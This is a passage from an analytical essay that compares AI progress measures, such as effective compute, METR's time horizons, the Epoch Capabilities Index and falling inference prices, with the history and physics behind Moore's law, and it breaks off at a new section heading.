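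Researchers summarise that growth as effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware by about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a fixed result by about 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. How long a halving of the reducible loss takes depends on which of the three continue:

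| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time for 90 times | Time for 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar only | 1.5 | 11.1 years | 9.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 | 3.4 years | 3.0 years |
| All three, rounded down | 10 | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |

With all three, the reducible loss halves about every two years, which looks similar to Moore's law. But only the hardware row shows the effect of better chips at a constant budget, and there the halving takes five to six times as long.

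These rates are quite uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth in computing power for notable training runs at 4.5 times a year since 2010, but the estimate it cites for 2022 to 2024 ranges from 1.5 to 11.8. Combined with algorithmic gains of 3 times a year, that range means a 90-fold increase would take anywhere from 15 months to three years. The ambiguity of the fits adds more uncertainty. At a growth rate of ten times a year, fits that differ by a factor of 14 to 146 give dates one to two years apart for when a developer will reach a given loss.

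Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three rates to measure. The basic approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much computing power is needed to reach it. If a method from 2023 needed nine units of computing power and one from 2025 needs one, algorithms improved threefold a year. The usual estimate of threefold a year comes partly from the decline in computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

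Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a much higher figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They combined about 40 benchmarks into a single capability scale for about 200 models, then estimated how much of the improvement in leading models came from more training compute and how much from better software. By their estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. With 6 in place of 3, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year, and a 90-fold increase would take less than a year and a half.

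That shortcut is probably a mistake, though. Benchmarks measure finished models, so Ho's factor of 6 presumably includes better reinforcement learning, which doesn't lower the base model's loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such gains separately, using an informal estimate from Anthropic of a further factor of 3 a year, which brings their total to more than 30. That total may be reasonable for capabilities, but it doesn't belong in a formula for pretraining loss. Multiplying the total by Ho's factor of 6 would count the same improvements twice.

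It is also unclear how much of the "algorithmic" gain comes from algorithms. *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that models have barely become better at learning from a given amount of data, and that most progress comes from more and better data, including examples that developers pay experts to produce. A person takes in perhaps 200 million words by adulthood, while the strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. As evidence, the essay notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy hidden training tricks that way. This evidence is suggestive at most, since rivals also hire each other's staff and read the same papers. If the essay is right, spending also pays for part of the algorithmic gain, which would then slow down along with spending.

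If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss curve must flatten over time. Starting from Chinchilla's loss under the 2024 refit, multiplying effective compute by ten each year would lower the loss by 0.053 in the first year, 0.035 in the second and 0.023 in the third. But in early 2026, OpenAI's published loss curve began falling about seven times as fast. If that change is real, either OpenAI's effective compute started to grow much faster or its new models follow a different scaling law from the old ones.

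### Are the returns diminishing?

Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). On Kaplan's 2020 curve, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss, from 6 to 3, therefore takes 20 doublings of computing power, or about a million times as much. In computer science, requirements that rise this steeply usually suggest that a method is close to brute force. Ord compares GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which used about 70 times the computing power of the one before. He notes that people in most fields would take it as bad news if visible progress required such a large increase in resources each time.

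In his view, better algorithms don't remove the problem. They divide the computing power needed for a given result by about three each year, but the next improvement still takes the same multiple of the computing power needed for the last. Only a method with larger exponents would lower that multiple. If α and β were both 0.5, for example, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the computing power instead of 50 or 90.

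The factor of a million is the wrong figure for judging what scaling can do, because Kaplan's formula treats the entire loss as avoidable. With a floor at 1.82, no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. Some of the remaining loss comes from text that no model could predict, such as a stranger's telephone number. Ord interprets the Chinchilla curve's bend away from a straight line as even worse scaling, but a floor produces exactly that bend. Halving the part of the loss that a model can learn to avoid takes 50 to 90 times as much computing power, roughly one GPT generation in Ord's comparison.

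That is still expensive. If spending grows by 2.5 times a year and each halving takes two years, a developer who pays $100 million for the first halving pays $625 million for the second, $3.9 billion for the third and $24 billion for the fourth, while each removes half as much loss as the one before. (Whether anyone can keep paying is a separate matter.)

The usual reply is that loss is the wrong measure of the benefit. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* grants that developers work ever harder for smaller changes in loss, but suggests that these changes could be disproportionately valuable. Pachocki makes the same argument in expecting larger leaps in intelligence near the floor.

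LeCun's formula for compounding errors shows how this could happen, if the chance of a mistake per step is proportional to the reducible loss. A model with a 2 percent chance of a mistake per step completes tasks of about 34 steps half the time. At 1 percent the length rises to 69 steps, and at 0.5 percent to 138. Each halving of the error rate adds more steps than the last, even though the loss falls by less.

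The same formula also shows a limit to the reply. If the reducible loss halves every two years, task length doubles every two years. But METR found that it doubles about every seven months. So either errors fall much faster than loss, or most of the growth in task length comes from something other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Both sides can find support in the history of scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3, more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, did not show the diminishing returns many people expected. By late 2024, optimism had faded. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their latest large training runs, and that OpenAI's new model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Then, in 2026, the loss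 of OpenAI's models fell quickly and the models solved open problems in mathematics. All of this is compatible with a smooth power law, because the law predicts loss, while people were reacting to abilities.

Ord accepts that commercial value could grow much faster than any technical measure. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West asks about OpenAI's charts of its computing power and revenue, both of which roughly tripled each year. If the added computing power caused all the added revenue, returns would not be diminishing. The charts can't establish that it did, and Ord suspects that causation runs mostly the other way, with revenue determining how much computing power OpenAI can afford. He doubts that ten times the computing power in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

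West also mentions a way to value progress that he considers too simple. It assumes that human workers earn a fixed hourly wage, so a task that takes them twice as long is worth twice as much. By that measure, METR's doubling time means that the value of the longest task an AI can do grows by about 3.3 times a year. Investment in computing hardware grows by only 2.5 times a year, so the value per dollar invested would be rising even though each halving of the loss costs more than the last. Better chips and algorithms account for the difference. But this comparison leaves out the cost of running the model on each task, which Ord thinks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks.

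## What Moore's law measured and why it lasted

Many people now use "Moore's law" to mean growth in computing power per dollar, one of the three rates behind the growth of effective compute. Gordon Moore's original, narrower claim was about how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each.

### The forecast of 1965

Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He described how putting more components, such as transistors, on a chip has two opposing effects on the cost of each one. It spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more components, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip, so fewer chips work.

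Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10 to make and each component has a 2 percent chance of spoiling it. With 10 components, 82 percent of chips work, and each working component costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 36 percent work, but the cost falls to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2 percent work, and the cost rises to $2.84. If engineers then halve the defect rate, the cost per working component is lowest with about 100 components, at 27 cents.

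Moore said in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. That number had been about ten in 1962, as he recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995). In 1965 he expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The chip with the lowest cost per component would then cost twice as much as its 1965 equivalent but have 20 times as many components.

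Moore based his ten-year forecast on a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line showed a doubling every year. It started at a single transistor in 1959, so 16 doublings brought it to 65,536 in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000.

If we start instead from the 50 components of 1965, ten doublings give 51,200, which is only about four months of growth short of the forecast. The growth rate matters much more than the starting count. Moore's own estimate for 1970 implied a 20-fold rise in five years, and continuing at that rate would give only 20,000 components by 1975.

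### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had indeed roughly doubled every year. He divided the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from clever design, which had filled more of the chip's surface with working components.

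Design had contributed the most, but the densest memory chips had so little unused space left that Moore expected it to add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had multiplied the number of components by 640 in 16 years, doubling it about every 21 months. He therefore predicted that the number would be doubling roughly every two years by the end of the decade.

The new rate was right, but the slowdown came earlier than Moore expected. Mollick (2006) explains that Moore was counting on a very dense type of memory then in development. The memory failed because natural background radiation corrupted its data, and the pace dropped almost at once.

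Mollick argues that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws. The 1965 version was about the cheapest chip to make, but by the early 1980s people applied it to memory chip density, and later to processor speed as well. Moore's 1975 chart left out 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to what manufacturers could have built. Including chips from those years would have made the line look much less regular.

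The doubling time varied too. Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The popular press usually gave 18 months, and nobody he asked could trace where that figure came from. Over 20 years, a doubling every 18 months multiplies density by about 10,000, while one every 26 months multiplies it by 600.

### Why the doublings continued

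Shrinking a transistor once improved nearly everything about it. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to do it in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Suppose engineers divide all the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 1.4, and adjust the chemical treatment of the silicon to match. The transistor then takes up half the area and switches 1.4 times as fast. Its current also falls by a factor of 1.4, so its power, which is voltage times current, halves. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip, but each square millimetre gives off the same amount of heat.

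Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by shrinking a transistor fivefold, and its measured behaviour closely matched the prediction. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls the rule necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law. Without Dennard scaling, chips would eventually have melted, but someone still had to find and fund a way to make the smaller transistors.

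Making them also required coordination, because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies at about the same time. The chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips, said it now needs five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high-volume production (TrendForce, 2026). A supplier that prepared for the wrong date or size could waste years of work, so from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that listed what each coming generation would require and when.

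Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the current roadmap from the Belgian research organisation imec. In it, imec schedules a new type of lithography machine, which prints finer patterns on silicon, for the chip generation due in 2028. Intel plans to use the machine for that generation but TSMC does not, which shows that chipmakers don't have to follow a roadmap.

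Each new factory also needed a larger market. A leading-edge factory now costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025). Spread over five years of production, $20 billion adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut) if the factory makes 600,000 wafers a year, but about $67,000 if it makes 60,000. For decades, buyers of memory chips made the larger volumes possible. Mollick reports that manufacturers brought out chips with four times the storage every two to three years and usually couldn't meet demand.

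Growing output also lowered costs. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described what people now call the experience curve, in which each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings cut the cost by 89 percent. When total output doubles at regular intervals, costs fall exponentially over time, just as they would if they depended only on the date.

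Mollick instead attributes the falling cost of memory chips to economies of scale, meaning that a factory is more efficient when it makes more chips at once. If production stopped growing, experience would still lower costs, though more and more slowly, while economies of scale would bring no further savings. Under either explanation, the fall in costs depended on customers buying ever more chips.

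Companies that departed from the common pace then lost market share to competitors. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on chip production. For the next generation of memory, which held 64 kilobits, the Japanese companies improved their existing designs, while most American companies tried to introduce techniques for the generation after that and ran into delays. The Japanese chips reached the market almost two years earlier, and by 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory. Mollick concludes that trying to innovate faster than Moore's law had become as damaging as falling behind it.

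### Eighteen times as many researchers

The steady doublings required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that sustaining them came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculated the effective number of researchers from 1971 to 2014 by dividing the total relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers.

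Bloom and colleagues assume that progress is proportional to research effort. If so, a workforce the size of the one in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to achieve a doubling that the 2014 workforce could achieve in two years.

The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. Other ways of adding up the industry's research give between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but that is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice the progress. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme correction for this, which halves the growth rate of research effort but still leaves a factor of about four.

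Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the result should surprise nobody, because going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a much larger step than going from one to two, and so takes more people. This is a fair objection to calling ideas "harder to find", since it is unclear why constant effort should normally produce a constant percentage improvement.

The doubling time in Moore's law stayed at about two years only because research effort doubled about every ten years. Anyone who extrapolated the trend also assumed, usually without saying so, that companies would keep adding researchers at that rate.

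### The trends that ended and the ones that continued

For about 30 years after Dennard's paper, chips became denser, faster and cheaper together, so it hardly mattered which trend people called Moore's law until the three trends diverged.

Dennard's paper points out one exception to his rule. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on, called the threshold. If leakage rises tenfold for every 0.1-volt reduction, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by 100. Rambus explains that chipmakers eventually could not lower the threshold and operating voltages any further.

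At a fixed voltage, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller and 1.4 times faster uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second, and in the mid-2000s chipmakers stopped raising it at the old rate. Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached only about 6 gigahertz. If speed had kept growing by a factor of about 1.4 every two years, the 2024 processors would have passed 120 gigahertz.

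Progress on speed and power is now modest. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to be up to 15 percent faster than its N2 process at the same power. TSMC began producing N2 in volume at the end of 2025.

Transistor density kept doubling about every two years until 2017, although the last generations in that period took longer to develop, according to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025). *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) states that Moore's law no longer governs transistor scaling. TSMC's figures are consistent with this. Its A14 process will fit just over 20 percent more logic into the same area than N2 did about three years earlier, and at that rate density takes about eleven years to double. Doubling every two years would have increased density by a factor of 2.8 in the same time. TSMC (2026) announced that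 A13, due in 2029, will save only another 6 percent of area.

Imec's roadmap makes it possible to estimate density up to 2038. Designers build chips from small standard blocks called cells. Multiplying a cell's height by the distance between neighbouring transistor gates gives a rough measure of the area that logic needs:

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Product (nm²) |
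|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Current | 48 | 132 | 6,336 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 |

From 2028 to 2038, density would rise by a factor of about 2.7, or one doubling every seven years. Doubling every two years would raise it by a factor of 32. Even the slower pace depends on CFET, a new design that stacks one transistor on top of another. CFET is expected by imec to become a candidate for production around 2033. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) reports that no proposed design beyond CFET seems able to continue the trend.

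**Transistor counts.** Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* shows that the number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years for more than half a century. The count can keep growing faster than density if manufacturers use more silicon. TSMC now joins several chips in packages up to 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. For 2028, it plans a version 14 times that area, with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in two years, but the extra silicon costs money. Moore's 1965 article was about making each component cheaper, which adding silicon doesn't do.

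Memory chips, once the main yardstick for Moore's law, have done worst. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, has been flat for over a decade. Smaller memory cells no longer cost less to make. In 2026 a shortage made memory more expensive.

Computing power per dollar has continued to rise for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance that an average dollar bought rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures use the chips' theoretical peak performance, so the gain in actual use may differ.

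Density alone cannot explain such fast growth. *CMOS 2.0* describes how chipmakers moved from Dennard's rule to processors with several cores, and then to chips specialised for particular tasks. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits both rising transistor counts and specialised design for AI. The gains from specialisation may eventually run out, as those from the clever packing of components did in the 1970s, but nobody has shown how close that limit is.

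GPU prices rose in 2026. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and later $16,000, according to The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A dollar spent on that card now buys about half as much computing power as it did at launch. Rents for the older H100 chip rose 35 percent between January and October, according to an investor's data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) suggests that manufacturing will become more expensive too. Demand has probably outgrown supply, so prices could fall again without any technical advance. The trend in computing power per dollar therefore depends on markets as well as engineering.

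### Was it a self-fulfilling target?

Mollick describes how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, as companies planned production around the expected doubling and their success made the law look accurate. Bloom and colleagues also note that research programmes often treated the doubling as a goal. Because lead times were several years, a shared target could plausibly keep the pace regular. American companies that tried to skip ahead of that pace in memory chips found it expensive.

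However, the target can't have started the trend. The number of components per chip had been doubling yearly for several years before Moore published his article, and he told Mollick that he didn't think anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast. His reasons for that forecast were mostly physical. Transistors were still far from the limits set by atoms and the charge of the electron, so manufacturers could keep making them smaller, but designers had little empty space left to fill on the chip.

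The law's defenders have also changed the target when it became hard to meet. In 2021 TSMC's chairman proposed that the law should refer to energy-efficient performance, according to TNO's *Semicon Deep Dive* (2025). In *Is Moore's law dead?*, imec says the law is still valid "in some ways". The law can't be proven wrong if people can choose a new measure whenever progress on the old one slows.

The slowdown in transistor density is the best evidence against the target being the main reason Moore's law lasted. Chipmakers still have roadmaps, strong competitors and enormous demand from AI companies, yet density now takes far longer than two years to double. The target probably helped to set the timing of each generation, but it worked only while smaller transistors were physically possible and customers paid for the factories to make them.

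## Comparing AI trends with Moore's law measure by measure

Moore's law was easy to check in its original form, because anyone with a microscope could count the components on a chip. Most of the AI trends that people compare with it are harder to interpret. Five questions help to judge whether a comparison holds:

1. What exactly doubles?
2. Does its unit have a true zero? Hours, dollars and components do, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning. Degrees Celsius don't, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
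3. What drives the growth?
4. What does each step cost?
5. Does the measure have a ceiling, as a percentage score has at 100?

Moore's law does well on these measures. It counts the components on a chip, and a count has a true zero. Smaller transistors and a growing research workforce drove the count up. Each generation made components cheaper, although factories became more expensive. The count has no maximum, though physics limits how small a component can be.

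### METR's time horizon

The AI trend that people most often compare with Moore's law is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced with 170 tasks and 13 models. METR computes it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, which is usually in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean (for 1 hour and 4 hours, that is 2 hours).
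2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The model's ability is α, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 3.6, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. Raising α to 4.2 doubles the horizon to 128 minutes, and each further increase of 0.6 doubles it again. Exponential growth in the horizon can therefore come from linear growth in α.

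The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

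METR's 2025 estimate of a doubling about every seven months covers models from 2019 onwards. The pace since 2024 has been faster, but the exact figure depends on the tasks used. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2024 then fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year.

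Other choices affect the horizons more than the growth rate. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human times. If those times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could all be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. Whether METR recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short by an average programmer's standard, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's.

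Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but equal multiples aren't necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, rather than assuming that every doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's about 40, which means much of the growth between them was within that easier range.

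The drivers are also less clear than they were for chips. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all contribute, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters. The chart may have become a target, as Moore's law did. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the longest horizon, and enormous sums being invested partly in the hope that the curve will keep rising.

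### When the models outgrew the test

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

Scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, stalled near 93 percent because, as Lee notes, about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors. The time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails at enough long tasks. Once a model solves nearly everything, that length lies somewhere beyond the hardest tasks, and estimating it is partly guesswork. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

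Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. The hardest tasks in the old set took people about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone with the right skills who is free for a month.

Marcus replies that the test is exhausted only at 50 percent success and that plenty of room remains at 80 percent. That is true, but the 80 percent horizon may add less information than it seems to. If every model's curve is equally steep, the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon (about a fifth when β is 0.6), so both double at the same rate. The 80 percent horizon adds information only if the steepness changes between models.

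METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

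### Success at real work and the cost of each task

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks are too unrealistic, and the human testers too few and too unrepresentative, for the chart to say much about automating real jobs. Data from inside OpenAI allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help:

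| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the implied doubling time of five months is close to METR's. At 80 percent success, the horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The curve became less steep because agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones.

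The calculation is crude, particularly at 80 percent, where it extends to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reports. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different work as the models improved. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly finds that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. The gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's chart. So that trend seems to hold for real research at 50 percent success, though with much shorter tasks, but there is little sign of it at the reliability most employers would want.

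As the number of components on a chip doubled, the cost of each component fell. Toby Ord asks whether the cost of an AI's attempt at a task is rising along with the task's length. If the horizon doubles every seven months and the cost of an attempt at a task of that length doubles every five, then after three years the tasks are 35 times as long but an attempt costs 147 times as much. An attempt that used to cost $10 per hour of human work would then cost $42 per hour. Because half of all attempts at the horizon fail, each success costs about twice as much as an attempt, plus the cost of someone's time to check which attempts worked.

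OpenAI's figures show rising spending but don't answer Ord's question. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent work costs about $53, close to the minimum METR pays its programmers. But spending may have risen simply because researchers are giving agents more tasks. To answer Ord's question, a developer would have to publish the cost per completed task at several task lengths for several generations of models.

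### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has one capability score and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty does no better than chance, and one whose capability is far above it scores close to 100 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between.

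This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 50 percent on a hard benchmark. If other models took both tests, their results show how much harder the second one is, and that difference is the gap between the old model and the new one. When models score near the maximum on one benchmark, researchers can add a harder one without starting a new scale, so the index has no ceiling as long as someone keeps writing harder tests.

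Epoch AI's index has no true zero. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no error range for either, because these two values fix the scale. Setting them to 0 and 20 would describe the same models equally well. Differences between scores would stay the same but ratios would change, so it is meaningless to say that the index doubled.

The number of points the index gains per year can change. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines, which met at a best-fit breakpoint of 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. With so few models, these estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1, and the breakpoint could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines did better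 than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on how strictly the comparison penalised the extra line. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so there may have been no sudden change. The breakpoint roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

A straight line on this index is compatible with METR's exponential. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and METR's 2025 figures put their time horizons at 137 and 19 minutes. That is a difference of nearly three doublings, at about 7 points each. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon would double every five and a half months. The same models can therefore show steady progress on one chart and exponential progress on another because the scales differ.

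Whether progress has sped up again depends on which developer's version of the index is used. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only a little faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of that acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If METR is right, AI is contributing more to its own progress than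 computers contributed to Moore's law when engineers used them to design better chips.

### Falling prices and smaller models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, whereas Moore's law brought a doubling every 18 months. A tenfold yearly fall is about a 32-fold fall over 18 months. Mollick could not trace the origin of the popular 18-month figure for Moore's law.

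Altman's comparison is fairer than most, because Moore's 1965 article was also about cost. Dollars have a true zero, and other data show a similar pace. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU between late 2022 and late 2024, or one halving about every three months. Better chips explain only a small part of this fall. If computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, a tenfold fall in price in one year requires a further factor of 6.7 from smaller models, better software or lower profit margins.

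The comparison with Moore's law fails because buyers can't use the savings in the same way. A thousand cheap transistors make a better chip than ten expensive ones, but a thousand cheap answers from a model like GPT-3.5 can't replace one answer from a much stronger model unless a checker can pick out the rare correct one. So falling prices for an old ability don't imply that new abilities are getting cheaper, and OpenAI's researchers are spending more on agents every month. The price of a fixed ability also matters little once hardly anyone wants it.

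The "densing law" is a similar claim about model size. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. They found that the highest density among models doubled about every three months.

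One well-known example is the shrinking size of models that score above 60 percent on MMLU. In April 2022 the smallest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, fell only about 34-fold, because PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion. Developers accept the longer training because small models are cheaper to run.

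This trend also has a lower limit. If the size needed had kept halving about every three months, a model with about 5 million parameters would pass the same exam today, which would require fitting enough law, medicine and history into ten megabytes.

### "5,000 times more capable"

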